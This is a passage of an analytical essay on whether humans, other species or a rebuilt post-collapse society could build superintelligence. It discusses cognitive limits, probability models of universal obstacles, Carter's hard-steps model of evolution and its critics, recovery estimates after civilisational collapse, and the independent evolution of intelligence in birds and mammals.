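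A culture helps most when people can divide a task among themselves. Suppose one step required holding fifty interacting ideas in mind at once, and no human could hold more than ten. A million people with excellent libraries would be no closer to taking that step. This is a simple version of Wolpert's worry that tools strengthen existing kinds of thought without adding new ones. But good notation and computers often reduce how much a person has to keep in mind, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a task contains such a step.

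A lineage that could alter its own biology might get past that limit by giving its descendants better memories. In an answer for Edge, an online magazine, Bostrom notes that human brain power, unlike the speed of light, is not a fixed constant. But Bostrom and Sandberg warn in *The Wisdom of Nature* that complex evolved systems are hard to enhance, and that attempts often fail or backfire when we understand the system poorly. This is a stronger reason to doubt that enhancement will succeed in the next century than in the next million years. A species with that much time could rely on selective breeding, which worked on dogs and maize long before people knew about genes.

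Better brains of the same kind may not overcome a species' limits. McGinn says that however large our descendants' frontal lobes become, they will not solve the mind-body problem if they still form their concepts from perception and introspection. Overcoming that limit would take a mind with a different design. Wolpert suggests that successors designed by humans, including AI, might escape human limits, and the first of them would not have to be superintelligent.

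Slowness can also turn a temporary limit into a permanent one. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) distinguishes what the laws of nature forbid from obstacles that people can overcome, but adds that solving a problem may be necessary to sustain the conditions for solving any others. A species that needed 100,000 years to redesign its brain might exhaust its soil or fuel first, while a faster species on the same planet could succeed.

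### Humans as the least intelligent technological species

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). He adds that humans filled this role because they got there first, not because they were especially well suited to it. If he is right, many other technological species could be more intelligent than humans, and a human failure would be weak evidence that they would fail too.

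The suggestion makes sense because culture changes much faster than bodies do. If intelligence had risen at a steady rate since our earliest human-like ancestors lived two million years ago, only 0.5% of the rise would have happened in the 10,000 years since farming began. A lineage that slowly becomes more intelligent should therefore start a civilisation soon after it becomes able to, and it will have computers before evolution can make it much more intelligent.

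The fossil record does not fit this story perfectly. People with brains about as large as ours lived some 300,000 years ago, long before anyone farmed. They may already have had the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation but lacked a stable climate or enough accumulated knowledge. Alternatively, human brains may have kept changing in ways that skulls do not show.

Wolpert also describes a chasm between the intelligence that survival requires and the intelligence that science requires, which is evidence against the suggestion. We might not expect a species that had barely managed to start farming to discover quantum mechanics as well. This evidence is not decisive, because farming and writing could require the same general abilities that make physics possible.

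A large evolutionary jump would also undermine the timing argument. If a change such as the origin of language greatly raised intelligence in one step, the first species to cross the threshold could have ended up well above it. The threshold probably also depends on other traits. A long-lived species with good hands and large, cooperative groups might start a civilisation with less intelligence than humans have, while a solitary species like an octopus might need more. Discovering a technological species less intelligent than humans would refute Bostrom's suggestion.

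The timing argument supports only the weaker conclusion that humans are probably close to the minimum intelligence a lineage like theirs needs to develop technology. It also applies to aliens. If they develop technology soon after they become able to, most will start out close to their own minimum, and their limits may resemble ours more than Bostrom's phrase suggests. They might become more intelligent later by altering themselves, but so might humans.

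### The mathematics of shared obstacles

If ten technological species each have an independent 20% chance of being able to build superintelligence, the probability that none of them can is 0.8^10, or about 11%. The probability that at least one can is therefore about 89%.

Now add a 10% chance that a universal limit makes superintelligence impossible for everyone. If N is the number of species, a is each one's chance of being able when there is no universal limit, and u is the chance that there is such a limit, the probability that at least one is able becomes

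(1 − u) × (1 − (1 − a)^N).

For ten species, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.9 × 0.89, or 80%. Adding more species cannot raise it above 90%, because in the remaining 10% of cases they all fail.

| Number of species | Chance that at least one is able, with no universal limit | With a 10% chance of a universal limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 80% |
| 20 | 99% | 89% |
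| 50 | 99.999% | 89.999% |

The 10% expresses how confident someone is that a universal limit exists. It is not a frequency, because such a limit either exists or does not. With enough species, each one's chance of being able to build advanced AI hardly affects the probability that at least one can. That probability depends almost entirely on u, which more attempts cannot change.

The same model shows how little follows from one failure. Suppose people somehow learned that humans are unable to build superintelligence. This was certain to happen if there is a universal limit, and had an 80% chance of happening if there is not. The probability of a universal limit therefore rises from 10% to

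0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 12%.

A human failure lowers the chance that at least one of ten other species could succeed only from 80% to 78%. A universal limit would become about as likely as not only after ten independent failures. Someone who already thought a universal limit much more likely would have less hope for the other species, but the human failure would account for little of that pessimism.

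But real species are unlikely to be independent, even if no universal limit exists. Suppose the task is equally likely to be hard, giving each species a 2% chance of being able to do it, or easier, giving each a 38% chance. Any one species still has a 20% chance overall. But the chance that at least one of ten species other than humans is able is only 59%, compared with 89% when each had an independent 20% chance. Learning that humans are unable would reduce it to 50%, because their failure suggests that the task is hard for everyone. Unlike with a universal limit, at least one of 1,000 species would almost certainly be able even if the task were hard.

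### Sorting the obstacles

Many of the obstacles to superintelligence could limit either one species or every mind, depending on how strong a version of the argument is correct. The last column of the table gives the condition, if there is one, under which each obstacle would stop every builder.

| Obstacle | Species or universal limit? | Would it stop every builder? |
|---|---|---|
| Small skulls, slow nerves and limited food | Species | No |
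| Each child has to learn from the beginning | Species | No |
| Concepts that humans cannot form | Species if closure is relative, universal if it is absolute | Only if closure is absolute and the builder needs those concepts |
| No mathematics for modelling a mind | Species if humans have not found it, universal if none exists | Only if none exists and the builder has to model a mind |
| Energy and speed limits on computing | Universal | No, they are far above the brain's level |
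| Chaos | Universal | No, it affects only some tasks |
| Questions that no computer can answer | Universal, if physics allows nothing more powerful than a computer | No, humans cannot answer them all either |
| Too many possible programs to search | Universal for blind search | Only if no better method exists |
| Diminishing returns to design | Universal, if they come from the task | Only if they stop progress too early |

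Vlerick and Boudry give a useful test for whether a limit is universal, which is whether any extraterrestrial would face it too, whatever its mental powers. For instance, nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe or predict with certainty an event that has no determining cause, and neither limit comes from a flaw in human thinking.

*Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) presents what it describes as a theorem about comprehension that applies to any real-world entity, including one that makes mistakes. If the theorem is correct, it limits mice and humans as well as a superintelligence. Humans are far more intelligent than mice despite that shared limit, so the theorem's generality alone gives no reason to rule out something far more intelligent than humans.

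Wolpert also considers the possibility that a species could answer questions that no computer can. Computer scientists study imaginary machines with an "oracle", a device that answers such questions, including whether any given program will ever stop. A machine with an oracle still cannot answer a similar question about machines of its own kind. A stronger oracle could answer it, but machines with that oracle would have the same limit, so the hierarchy never ends. If physics permitted oracles, a species that used them could have abilities that no ordinary computer could reproduce, and Deutsch's argument from universality would fail. No known physical process works as an oracle, so all builders are probably on the lowest level of the hierarchy.

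A universal limit can also affect species differently. Suppose no mind could ever build one more capable than itself. Humans could then never build superintelligence, but a species that had evolved to be far more intelligent than humans could, because superintelligence is defined by comparison with humans, not with its builder.

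## How hard it is for evolution to produce a technological species

Nobody can build superintelligence on a planet where no technological species evolves. The existence of humans makes it hard to judge how often such species evolve, because of an observation selection effect. Humans would find themselves on a planet where one had evolved, however rare such planets are. The timing of human evolution may be better evidence, because humans could have appeared early or late in Earth's history.

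### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time evolution took to produce humans is similar to the lifetime of a star like the Sun. Humans appeared almost 5 billion years after Earth formed, and such a star burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years. These times seem unrelated, since one depends on biology and the other on nuclear fusion, so they could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand or a million.

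Carter asked how long evolution would take, on average, to produce intelligent observers on a planet that stayed habitable forever. He considered three answers, which The Space Review's *Evolving intelligent life took billions of years*, an article by four of his critics, sets out:

- Far less than the Sun's lifetime, perhaps millions of years. Humans should then have appeared on a much younger Earth, unless something delayed them, and Carter could not think what that would be.
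- About the Sun's lifetime. Biology and nuclear fusion would then have to run on the same timescale by chance.
- Far longer than the Sun's lifetime, perhaps trillions of years. Most planets would then never produce observers.

Carter chose trillions of years or so because it removes the coincidence. If evolution usually takes much longer than a star's lifetime, the few observers who exist must still have evolved before their star made their planet uninhabitable. They will therefore find, as humans do, that evolution took a time comparable to the star's lifetime. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (May 2026) describes evolution in this case as limited by astrophysics as well as by biology.

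His reasoning resembles SSA, whereas SIA would favour the shorter times.

### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

Carter attributed the long wait to hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary change that is needed for intelligent life but is expected to take longer than a planet can support complex life. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on the time available. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares this to rolling two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

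In the hard-steps model, several hard steps have to happen on a planet in a fixed order. Once one has happened, the next has a small chance of happening each year, and that chance stays constant. All other evolutionary changes happen so quickly that the time they take can be ignored.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, illustrates what this implies with an example. Suppose you have an hour to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock takes ten times as long as the one before. You will almost always run out of time, but about once in 10,000 attempts you will open all five.

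| Lock | Usual average time | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | | 14 minutes |

The five-dial lock usually takes 100 hours to open and the four-dial lock 10, but on attempts that succeed within an hour, both take about equally long. Each is almost as likely to open in the last minute of the hour as in the first. If you know only that both opened in time, you can learn almost nothing from their timing about which was harder.

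The mathematics is simple when every step is hard. A step with an average wait of τ has a chance of about t/τ of happening within a much shorter time t. The chance of completing n steps in the right order within time t is therefore about

t^n / (n! × τ₁ × τ₂ × … × τₙ),

where n! is the number of possible orders, only one of which counts. This chance grows as t^n, so if there are four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is sixteen times as likely to complete them.

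On the rare planets where all n steps happen, they behave like n points dropped at random on a line as long as the habitable lifetime, t_h. On average the points divide the line into n + 1 equal parts, so the expected time of step m is

m × t_h / (n + 1).

The waiting times τ do not appear in this formula, so the steps should be roughly evenly spaced no matter how hard each one is. The time left after the last step should be about as long as the gap between steps.

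### How many steps led to humans

Humans are the last of the n hard steps in the sequence that led to them, so on average they should appear n/(n + 1) of the way through Earth's habitable lifetime. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, works through a case in which Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years and humans appear after 4.56 billion, or 80% of the way through. Setting n/(n + 1) to 0.8 gives n = 4. The four steps would then occur, on average, 1.14, 2.28, 3.42 and 4.56 billion years after Earth formed, leaving another 1.14 billion years of habitability.

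Dividing the time taken, 4.56 billion years, by the time left, 1.14 billion years, gives the same answer of four hard steps. The number of hard steps therefore depends heavily on how much longer Earth will remain habitable. Carter at first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, so he estimated only one or two hard steps.

But the Sun brightens as it ages, and Earth will become too hot for complex life long before the Sun runs out of hydrogen. Warming also speeds up rock weathering, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, so plants may run out of it before the heat kills them. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* estimates that complex life has about another billion years. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, cite models that put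 the end of the biosphere, or at least of most land plants, between 1.0 and 1.9 billion years from now. By 2007 Carter thought there had probably been between four and eight hard steps, though he said two would be more likely if Earth had 2 billion years or more left.

Even if the habitable lifetime were certain, the date of human arrival would be weak evidence about the number of hard steps. For n steps, the probability density of finishing 80% of the way through the habitable lifetime is n × 0.8^(n−1), which is 1.0 for one step, 2.0 for four and 1.0 for twelve. The date therefore favours four steps over either one or twelve by a factor of only two. Researchers need evidence from earlier in Earth's history to narrow down the number.

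### Candidates for the hard steps

If a step is so improbable that most planets never complete it, it should have happened only once on Earth. Mills and colleagues surveyed eight publications that propose between two and ten hard steps each. All eight include the origin of life and the origin of humans. The other popular candidates are the origins of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and multicellular animals. The average gap between these five events, dated by the oldest undisputed evidence for each, is 0.84 billion years, which is close to how much longer Earth may remain habitable.

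The origin of life is the most doubtful of the five, because life may have appeared within 0.4 billion years of Earth becoming habitable. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, Hanson (1998) argues that a selection effect weakens the common inference that life starts easily, since a planet with observers must have completed its early steps in time to leave room for the later ones. If there were four hard steps in 5.7 billion years, the chance that the earliest would happen within 0.4 billion years is 1 − (1 − 0.4/5.7)^4, or about 25%. A quick start is therefore compatible with life being extremely rare. Carter also considers that life may have begun on Mars and reached Earth in meteorites, which would have given it more time. He counts six hard steps if it did and five if it did not.

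*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) analyses the dates of several transitions with a Bayesian model and concludes that their expected waiting times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The dates alone can hardly support "many orders of magnitude", because transitions with expected waiting times of ten and a billion times Earth's lifetime would look the same on a planet where both had happened. That part of the conclusion must depend largely on the model's prior probabilities.

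### Watson's delays

Watson thinks the basic model leaves out how slowly a planet responds to new forms of life. Cyanobacteria, the only bacteria with oxygenic photosynthesis, began producing oxygen about half a billion years before it built up in the air, because gases and minerals at Earth's surface absorbed it at first. The build-up, known as the Great Oxidation Event, started about 2.45 billion years ago. Watson estimates that another billion years or more passed between the origin of eukaryotes and the environmental changes that led to large animals. He suggests that fungi and algae eventually spread onto land and broke down rock, which removed carbon dioxide from the air and set off global ice ages.

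The next hard step could not happen during these delays. If they add up to D, the steps have only t_h − D in which to occur, and the last one comes n/(n + 1) of the way through that shorter period. Adding the delays back gives an expected arrival time of

(n × t_h + D) / (n + 1).

With D = 1.5 billion years and the same dates as before, n is 2.7. The table shows how both versions depend on the time Earth has left.

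| Habitable time left, in billions of years | Hard steps without delays | Hard steps with 1.5 billion years of delays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| 1.0 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| 1.14 (Watson's case) | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5.44 (Carter's first assumption) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Since the arrival of humans counts as one hard step, Watson concludes that there were only one or two others. His candidates are oxygenic photosynthesis and the origin of eukaryotes. Oxygenic photosynthesis couples two separate light-capturing systems to a catalyst that splits water, and plants and algae acquired it only by taking in cyanobacteria. He is less sure about eukaryotes, which appeared fairly soon after oxygen entered the air and may have been a nearly inevitable result.

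Watson counts the evolution of humans as a hard step because he sees nothing fundamental that would have prevented a technological species from evolving at any time in the last 500 million years. If he is right, the evolutionary argument for AI is weaker, since engineers might have to repeat a lucky step.

### Evolution without hard steps

Carter rejected a fast route to intelligence because he could not see what would have delayed it on Earth. Mills and colleagues answer that Earth's environment delayed it. They propose there were no hard steps and each major change happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it. Most of their evidence concerns oxygen.

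| | Oxygen needed, as a share of today's level | When Earth reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotes | 0.001% to 0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1% to 1% | Disputed |
| Permanent human settlement | 53% to 59% | Reliably, about 400 million years ago |
| Fire in the open air | About 88% | Around the same time |

On these figures, for the first 91% of Earth's history, humans could not have lived here and no other species could have smelted metal over an open fire. Measured from when the air became breathable, humans took 0.4 billion years to evolve and may have about a billion left. Dividing the first number by the second gives an estimate of 0.4 hard steps, so hard steps are no longer needed to explain the timing.

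Carter had answered a similar objection in 2007 by arguing that the oxygen came from living things, so the wait for it was part of evolution and could itself have depended on a hard step. Mills and colleagues argue that once photosynthesis had evolved, oxygen was bound to build up eventually. The disagreement is therefore about whether photosynthesis was improbable. Oxygen levels cannot explain when photosynthesis evolved, because it evolved before there was much oxygen. Mills and colleagues suggest that it had to wait for the seas to cool below about 70°C, or for more land and fresh water. Many climate modellers think the early seas were never that hot.

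An environmental explanation of eukaryotes has better support. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the palaeontologist Emmanuelle Javaux has described Australian fossils that she interprets as eukaryotes, some of them hundreds of millions of years older than any previously known. If she is right, eukaryotes appeared even sooner after the rise of oxygen than Watson assumed.

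Mills and colleagues also offer three reasons why the candidate steps might seem to have happened only once even if they were not improbable.

**Lost lineages.** A change that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving. Plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to a cell that took in a cyanobacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired photosynthesis in much the same way about 100 million years ago. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would recognise its fossils as evidence of a second case.

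The first species to make a change may occupy the niche and outcompete later arrivals. Bacteria twice evolved ways to live on light, using different pigments. One system uses light more efficiently and the other uses protein more efficiently, so neither has displaced the other, but together they may leave no room for a third. Not everyone accepts this kind of explanation for eukaryotes. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that the biologists Booth and Doolittle have called it "ecologically naive" to suppose that modern eukaryotes drove all their near relatives to extinction.

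Life can destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. It probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen. Photosynthesis then added oxygen to the air, so life could no longer start in the same way, although existing life carried on. Humans may have done something similar by driving out other lineages that were developing the same kind of intelligence.

These explanations make uniqueness weaker evidence that a step was hard, but they do not show that any particular step was easy. *Paulinella* shows that taking in a cyanobacterium was not extraordinarily difficult, but not how hard it was for cyanobacteria to evolve photosynthesis.

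Mills and colleagues propose a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but do not claim to have refuted it. They argue that something like humans was a more predictable result of Earth's history than Carter supposed, though they do not think *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable. They also accept that Earth's mass, composition or distance from the Sun may have been unusual. On other planets, oxygen might build up too late, or never, even if photosynthesis evolved easily. In that case, the planet's geology would create hard steps of its own.

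### The replies from Hanson and Watson

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He distinguishes a search that can succeed at any time from a fixed delay, a wait for the right conditions, and a condition that a planet meets at the start or never. He grants that any one of the known transitions could have been a delay or a wait for the right conditions. But he objects that Mills and colleagues do not explain why the gaps between the transitions are similar in length to one another and to the time Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this similarity, which Hanson would otherwise consider a remarkable coincidence.

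The similarity between the gaps is weaker evidence than it seems. They range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years, and the candidates are not a random selection, because Watson rules out events that occurred close together. The time left is better evidence, since nobody chose it to fit the model. But it is a single number, known only to within a factor of about two, and Mills and colleagues can reply that a planet's geological changes and the brightening of its star both take billions of years.

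Hanson also asks why, if intelligent life evolves easily, humans see no sign of it elsewhere. The Great Filter is whatever makes it improbable that dead matter leads to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. If intelligence evolves easily, the filter would have to lie at some other step.

Watson similarly defends the model, saying it offers the simplest explanation for the lack of visible aliens, accounts for Carter's coincidence and correctly predicts that the hardest transitions will be spread through Earth's history. But he calls it a "toy" model and concedes there is no obvious reason for evolution to consist of a few hard steps and many easy ones. He also accepts that slow but predictable changes to the planet are a defensible alternative.

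### A test on other planets

Earth's history is a single case, and both sides of the debate can explain most of it. Planets around other stars could provide more cases, because oxygen in their atmospheres might show whether photosynthesis has evolved there.

| Possibility | What astronomers should find on Earth-like planets |
|---|---|
| The origin of life is a hard step | Hardly any signs of life |
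| Life starts easily, but oxygenic photosynthesis is a hard step | Some planets with life, almost none with oxygen-rich air |
| There are no hard steps | Oxygen-rich air on most planets that are old enough |

Oxygen alone would not show that a planet has life. Ultraviolet light can split water vapour, and if the hydrogen escapes into space, the oxygen remains. A planet that loses its oceans in a runaway greenhouse effect could build up a thick oxygen atmosphere without any life. Watson therefore recommends looking for oxygen together with methane. The two gases destroy each other, so finding both suggests that something, probably life, keeps replacing them. The Galileo spacecraft found this combination when it observed Earth.

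The absence of oxygen could mislead astronomers too. Donoghue and colleagues describe a model by Horne and others in which photosynthesis that evolves too early locks away phosphorus, a nutrient it depends on, in sea-floor rocks. Oxygen then takes longer to build up, and in some cases never does. The model also counts against the claim that oxygen was bound to follow photosynthesis. Many of the planets that are easiest to study orbit red dwarfs, whose dim red light would make it harder for oxygenic photosynthesis to evolve.

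Finding one planet with oxygen would not settle the question, because hard steps are rare but not impossible. A sample of planets with life would be more informative. If half of all such planets had oxygen, the chance of finding none with it in a sample of ten would be about one in a thousand. But even if oxygen is common, later steps could still be hard. Carter says discovering widespread photosynthesis would refute his five-step and six-step versions but favour a two-step version, in which the hard steps are the evolution of eukaryotes and of humans.

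Astronomers could not yet carry out the test in August 2025. According to Donoghue and colleagues, the atmospheres astronomers could study most easily were those of gas giants around small, faint stars. Trying to study the atmospheres of rocky planets, such as those of the red dwarf Trappist-1, took them to the limits of their technology. Watson expects the first answers in the next few decades.

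### How often a technological species appears

If Mills and colleagues are right, technological species should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. They do not estimate how common, and the total number of such species also depends heavily on how many planets start out enough like Earth. But the evolution of a technological species would no longer be the main obstacle to the cosmic claim.

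If evolution has hard steps, the chance that a given planet produces a technological species could be anywhere from a small fraction to nearly zero. Each planet has its own chance of completing a hard step, so the limit applies to planets rather than to a single species or the whole universe. More planets always raise the chance that at least one succeeds, but the timing of evolution on Earth cannot show how many it would take.

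The table gives the chance per planet for Watson's original case, which has four hard steps in 5.7 billion years, and for a case with three hard steps and 1.5 billion years of delays. For simplicity, every step has the same average wait.

| Average wait for each step | Four steps, no delays | Three steps, with delays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 habitable lifetimes | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 1,000 habitable lifetimes | 1 in 24 trillion | 1 in 15 billion |
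| 1 million habitable lifetimes | 1 in 2.4 × 10^25 | 1 in 1.5 × 10^19 |

Suppose there are 10^20 suitable planets, and that evolving a technological species requires several "hard steps", changes that are unlikely to happen while a planet remains habitable. If each step takes on average a million times as long as a planet stays habitable, about 17 planets would produce a technological species if there were three hard steps. With four, the chance that even one planet would do so is about 1 in 240,000. The fossil record would look much the same in both cases.

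## Whether another species or a rebuilt society on Earth could do it

If the humans alive now never build superintelligence, others on Earth might still try. Society might collapse and recover, the biology of our descendants might change, or another species might develop technology after humans die out. None of these builders would have to start from the origin of life, because animals with brains already exist. Complex life on Earth probably has about another billion years left.

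### What survivors of a collapse would have

People who rebuilt society after a collapse would have the same limits as a species that we do. A second attempt would help if the first had ended in a war or a pandemic, but not if humans lacked the ability to build superintelligence.

Luisa Rodriguez, in a draft from 2019 and 2020, considers a collapse so severe that the survivors return to hunting and gathering. They would have to develop farming and industry again. Farming is probably the easier of the two, because people in several regions began it independently within about 5,000 years, once the last glacial period had ended and the climate was stable. Industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, but this is weak evidence that it was unlikely, because it spread so quickly that no other region had time to industrialise independently.

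In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), the biologist Ernst Mayr said that only one of at least 20 civilisations in the last 10,000 years had developed radio. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that Europeans had destroyed the Aztec civilisation before anyone could find out whether it would develop radio too.

Survivors would have some advantages over their ancestors. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez estimates that about 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to take part in a nuclear war. Books can last for centuries in a dry climate. Survivors could also melt down scrap metal before they learned to smelt ore. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years to develop, but a survivor could take one from an abandoned machine. A society that recovered within 500 years could use all of these, but after 20,000 years the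 books would be gone and most of the steel would have rusted away.

Fuel would be harder to get because people have already used much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach. Rodriguez thinks enough remains for a recovery. In 2018 a single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice what Britain produced in 1850. Charcoal could replace some coal, but making it requires a lot of forest. She is less confident that resources would last through many recoveries, so each industrial society may make the next one less likely.

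### How long recovery would take

In *How long until recovery after collapse*, Florian Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years. He allows 2,000 years to establish farming, based on archaeology in the Near East, and 2,500 for farming societies to become complex states, based on the histories of 23 regions. The last 500 years are for industrialisation, which he dates from when the share of people working on farms began a long decline.

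These figures show how long each change took where it happened, not how likely it was. Modern humans lived for about 200,000 years before any of them farmed. Jehn expects survivors to reach a pre-industrial level again but is unsure whether they would get further, partly because of the depleted coal and metals.

Rodriguez starts with the roughly 10,000 years between the first farms and the first factories, then divides that by a number between 3 and 90 to account for the head start survivors would have.

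| Estimate | Years to reach industry | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Jehn | 3,400 to 8,500 | Good conditions at every stage |
| Rodriguez, no head start | 500 to 30,000 | Industry had a 50% chance of starting as soon as it did |
| Rodriguez, no head start, pessimistic | 4,400 to 280,000 | Industry had a 10% chance of starting as soon as it did |
| Rodriguez, with head start | 100 to 3,700 | The 10,000-year average, divided by 3 to 90 |
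| Rodriguez, with head start, pessimistic | 1,000 to 33,000 | A 90,000-year average, divided by 3 to 90 |

Most of the estimated head start comes from Rodriguez's guess that surviving institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for the scientific method, would make recovery 5 to 10 times faster. She calls this guess very speculative. Without it, her other factors multiply to between 0.5 and 9 times the original speed, so recovery could take longer than industrialisation did the first time.

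She puts the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%. Her figures match a simple model in which extinction and recovery each have a constant chance of happening every year. If the average wait is E years for extinction and R years for recovery, the chance that recovery comes first is

E / (E + R).

She takes E to be 870,000 years, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived natural dangers. With R at 30,000 years, the chance of recovery is 97%. If E is only 14,000 years, the most pessimistic value she considers, the chance falls to 32%.

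The model leaves out extinction from human causes, such as another war. It also assumes that recovery is always possible, and Rodriguez has since grown more worried that it might not be. When she published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that extreme climate change could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. Survivors would then have to last that long before they could start rebuilding.

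### Descendants with different biology

Over a million years, human biology could change through natural selection, selective breeding or genetic engineering. Our altered descendants would have the best chance of overcoming a limit specific to our species, since they would start with hands, language and perhaps some of our records. But a species that could redesign its brain would probably have kept its technology, so genetic engineering is most useful to a civilisation that never collapsed.

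Descendants who lost their technology would depend on natural selection, which might not favour intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species that lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain about a third the size of ours. Some researchers think its ancestors had much larger brains. If they are right, a human lineage can evolve a much smaller brain where being smaller and needing less food is more useful.

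### Intelligence that evolved more than once

If humans died out, the next technological species would probably descend from an animal that was already intelligent. Elephants, crows and octopuses all solve problems and use tools. Our last common ancestor with elephants was a small mammal that lived roughly 100 million years ago. With crows, it was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago, and with octopuses, it was probably a tiny sea worm that lived more than 550 million years ago. The worm was certainly not intelligent, so octopuses evolved their intelligence separately from us.

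For a long time it was unclear whether birds had evolved intelligence separately from mammals. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes the dispute. Mammals reason with the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons. Birds have no such sheet, but their dorsal ventricular ridge contains similar circuits. In 1969 the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two regions grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately.

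In 2025 two teams tested this by identifying individual brain cells by their active genes. Fernando García-Moreno's team followed developing brains in chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits were much alike, but they developed at different times, in a different order and in different places. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues compared cells from chickens, mice and reptiles and found that birds and mammals make similar circuits from different types of neuron.

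Birds and mammals seem to have evolved advanced brain circuits separately, but partly from components inherited from a common ancestor. Zaremba and her colleagues also found that birds and mammals share most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons. A third study found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that controls how these brain regions develop.

Crows evolved complex learning and problem-solving separately from humans. This is good evidence that these abilities are not a hard step for animals that already have brains, because a hard step is unlikely to happen even once, let alone twice. An observation selection effect cannot explain the crows' abilities, since humans would exist whether or not crows were clever.

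No other living species has cumulative technology, in which each generation improves on what the last one made. Mills and colleagues argue that humans differ from other animals only in degree, and that Neanderthals may have been a second species with human-like intelligence. But Neanderthals separated from our ancestors less than a million years ago, so they had already inherited most of what made humans intelligent.

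Suppose, for illustration, that ten nonhuman lineages have each been about as intelligent as crows or apes for ten million years, and that none has developed cumulative technology. Their combined time at that level is 100 million years. If such a lineage develops cumulative technology once in 100 million years on average, the chance that none would have done so by now is 37%, and ten lineages would do so about 100 times in the next billion years. If the rate is a million times lower, it is almost certain that none would have done so by now, and the chance that any will in the next billion years is one in 10,000. The evidence from other animals is therefore of little help in telling which rate is right.

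### Gould and Conway Morris

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He started from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of animal fossils about half a billion years old. It contains many strange body plans, and Gould thought luck largely determined which survived. One of the animals, *Pikaia*, was a small swimmer related to the ancestors of vertebrates. If its kind had died out, there might have been no fish, birds or mammals. Gould therefore thought a second run would almost certainly not produce anything like human intelligence.

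Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, argued the opposite in *Life's Solution* (2003). He thinks the problems animals face have only a few good solutions, so different lineages keep evolving the same ones. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, separately evolved eyes that work like cameras. He expects evolution to produce something like human intelligence wherever complex life flourishes, although he suspects that life itself is very rare.

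The two views conflict less than they seem to. Even if some lineage was bound to become intelligent, luck could decide which one, and the species that builds superintelligence need not be a vertebrate. But Conway Morris's best examples are traits that evolved many times, which cumulative technology did not.

Gould's argument also matters less for what would happen after human extinction. Evolution would continue from the present, with thousands of species of birds and mammals, and would not have to repeat the lucky survival of *Pikaia*'s relatives.

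### Whether evolution favours intelligence

Mayr thought high intelligence was extremely unlikely to evolve. He estimated that as many as 50 billion species have lived on Earth, only one of which could found a civilisation. By contrast, useful traits such as eyes evolved dozens of times. He concluded that either natural selection does not favour high intelligence or such intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire, perhaps because brains need so much energy.

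Sagan answered that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". He also argued that there could be many routes to a species able to build radio telescopes, each unlikely but together quite probable. Mayr objected that bacteria, fungi and plants have done very well without intelligence. Mayr is right that the drawbacks of greater intelligence often outweigh the benefits, but Sagan's argument only requires the benefits to be greater in a few lineages.

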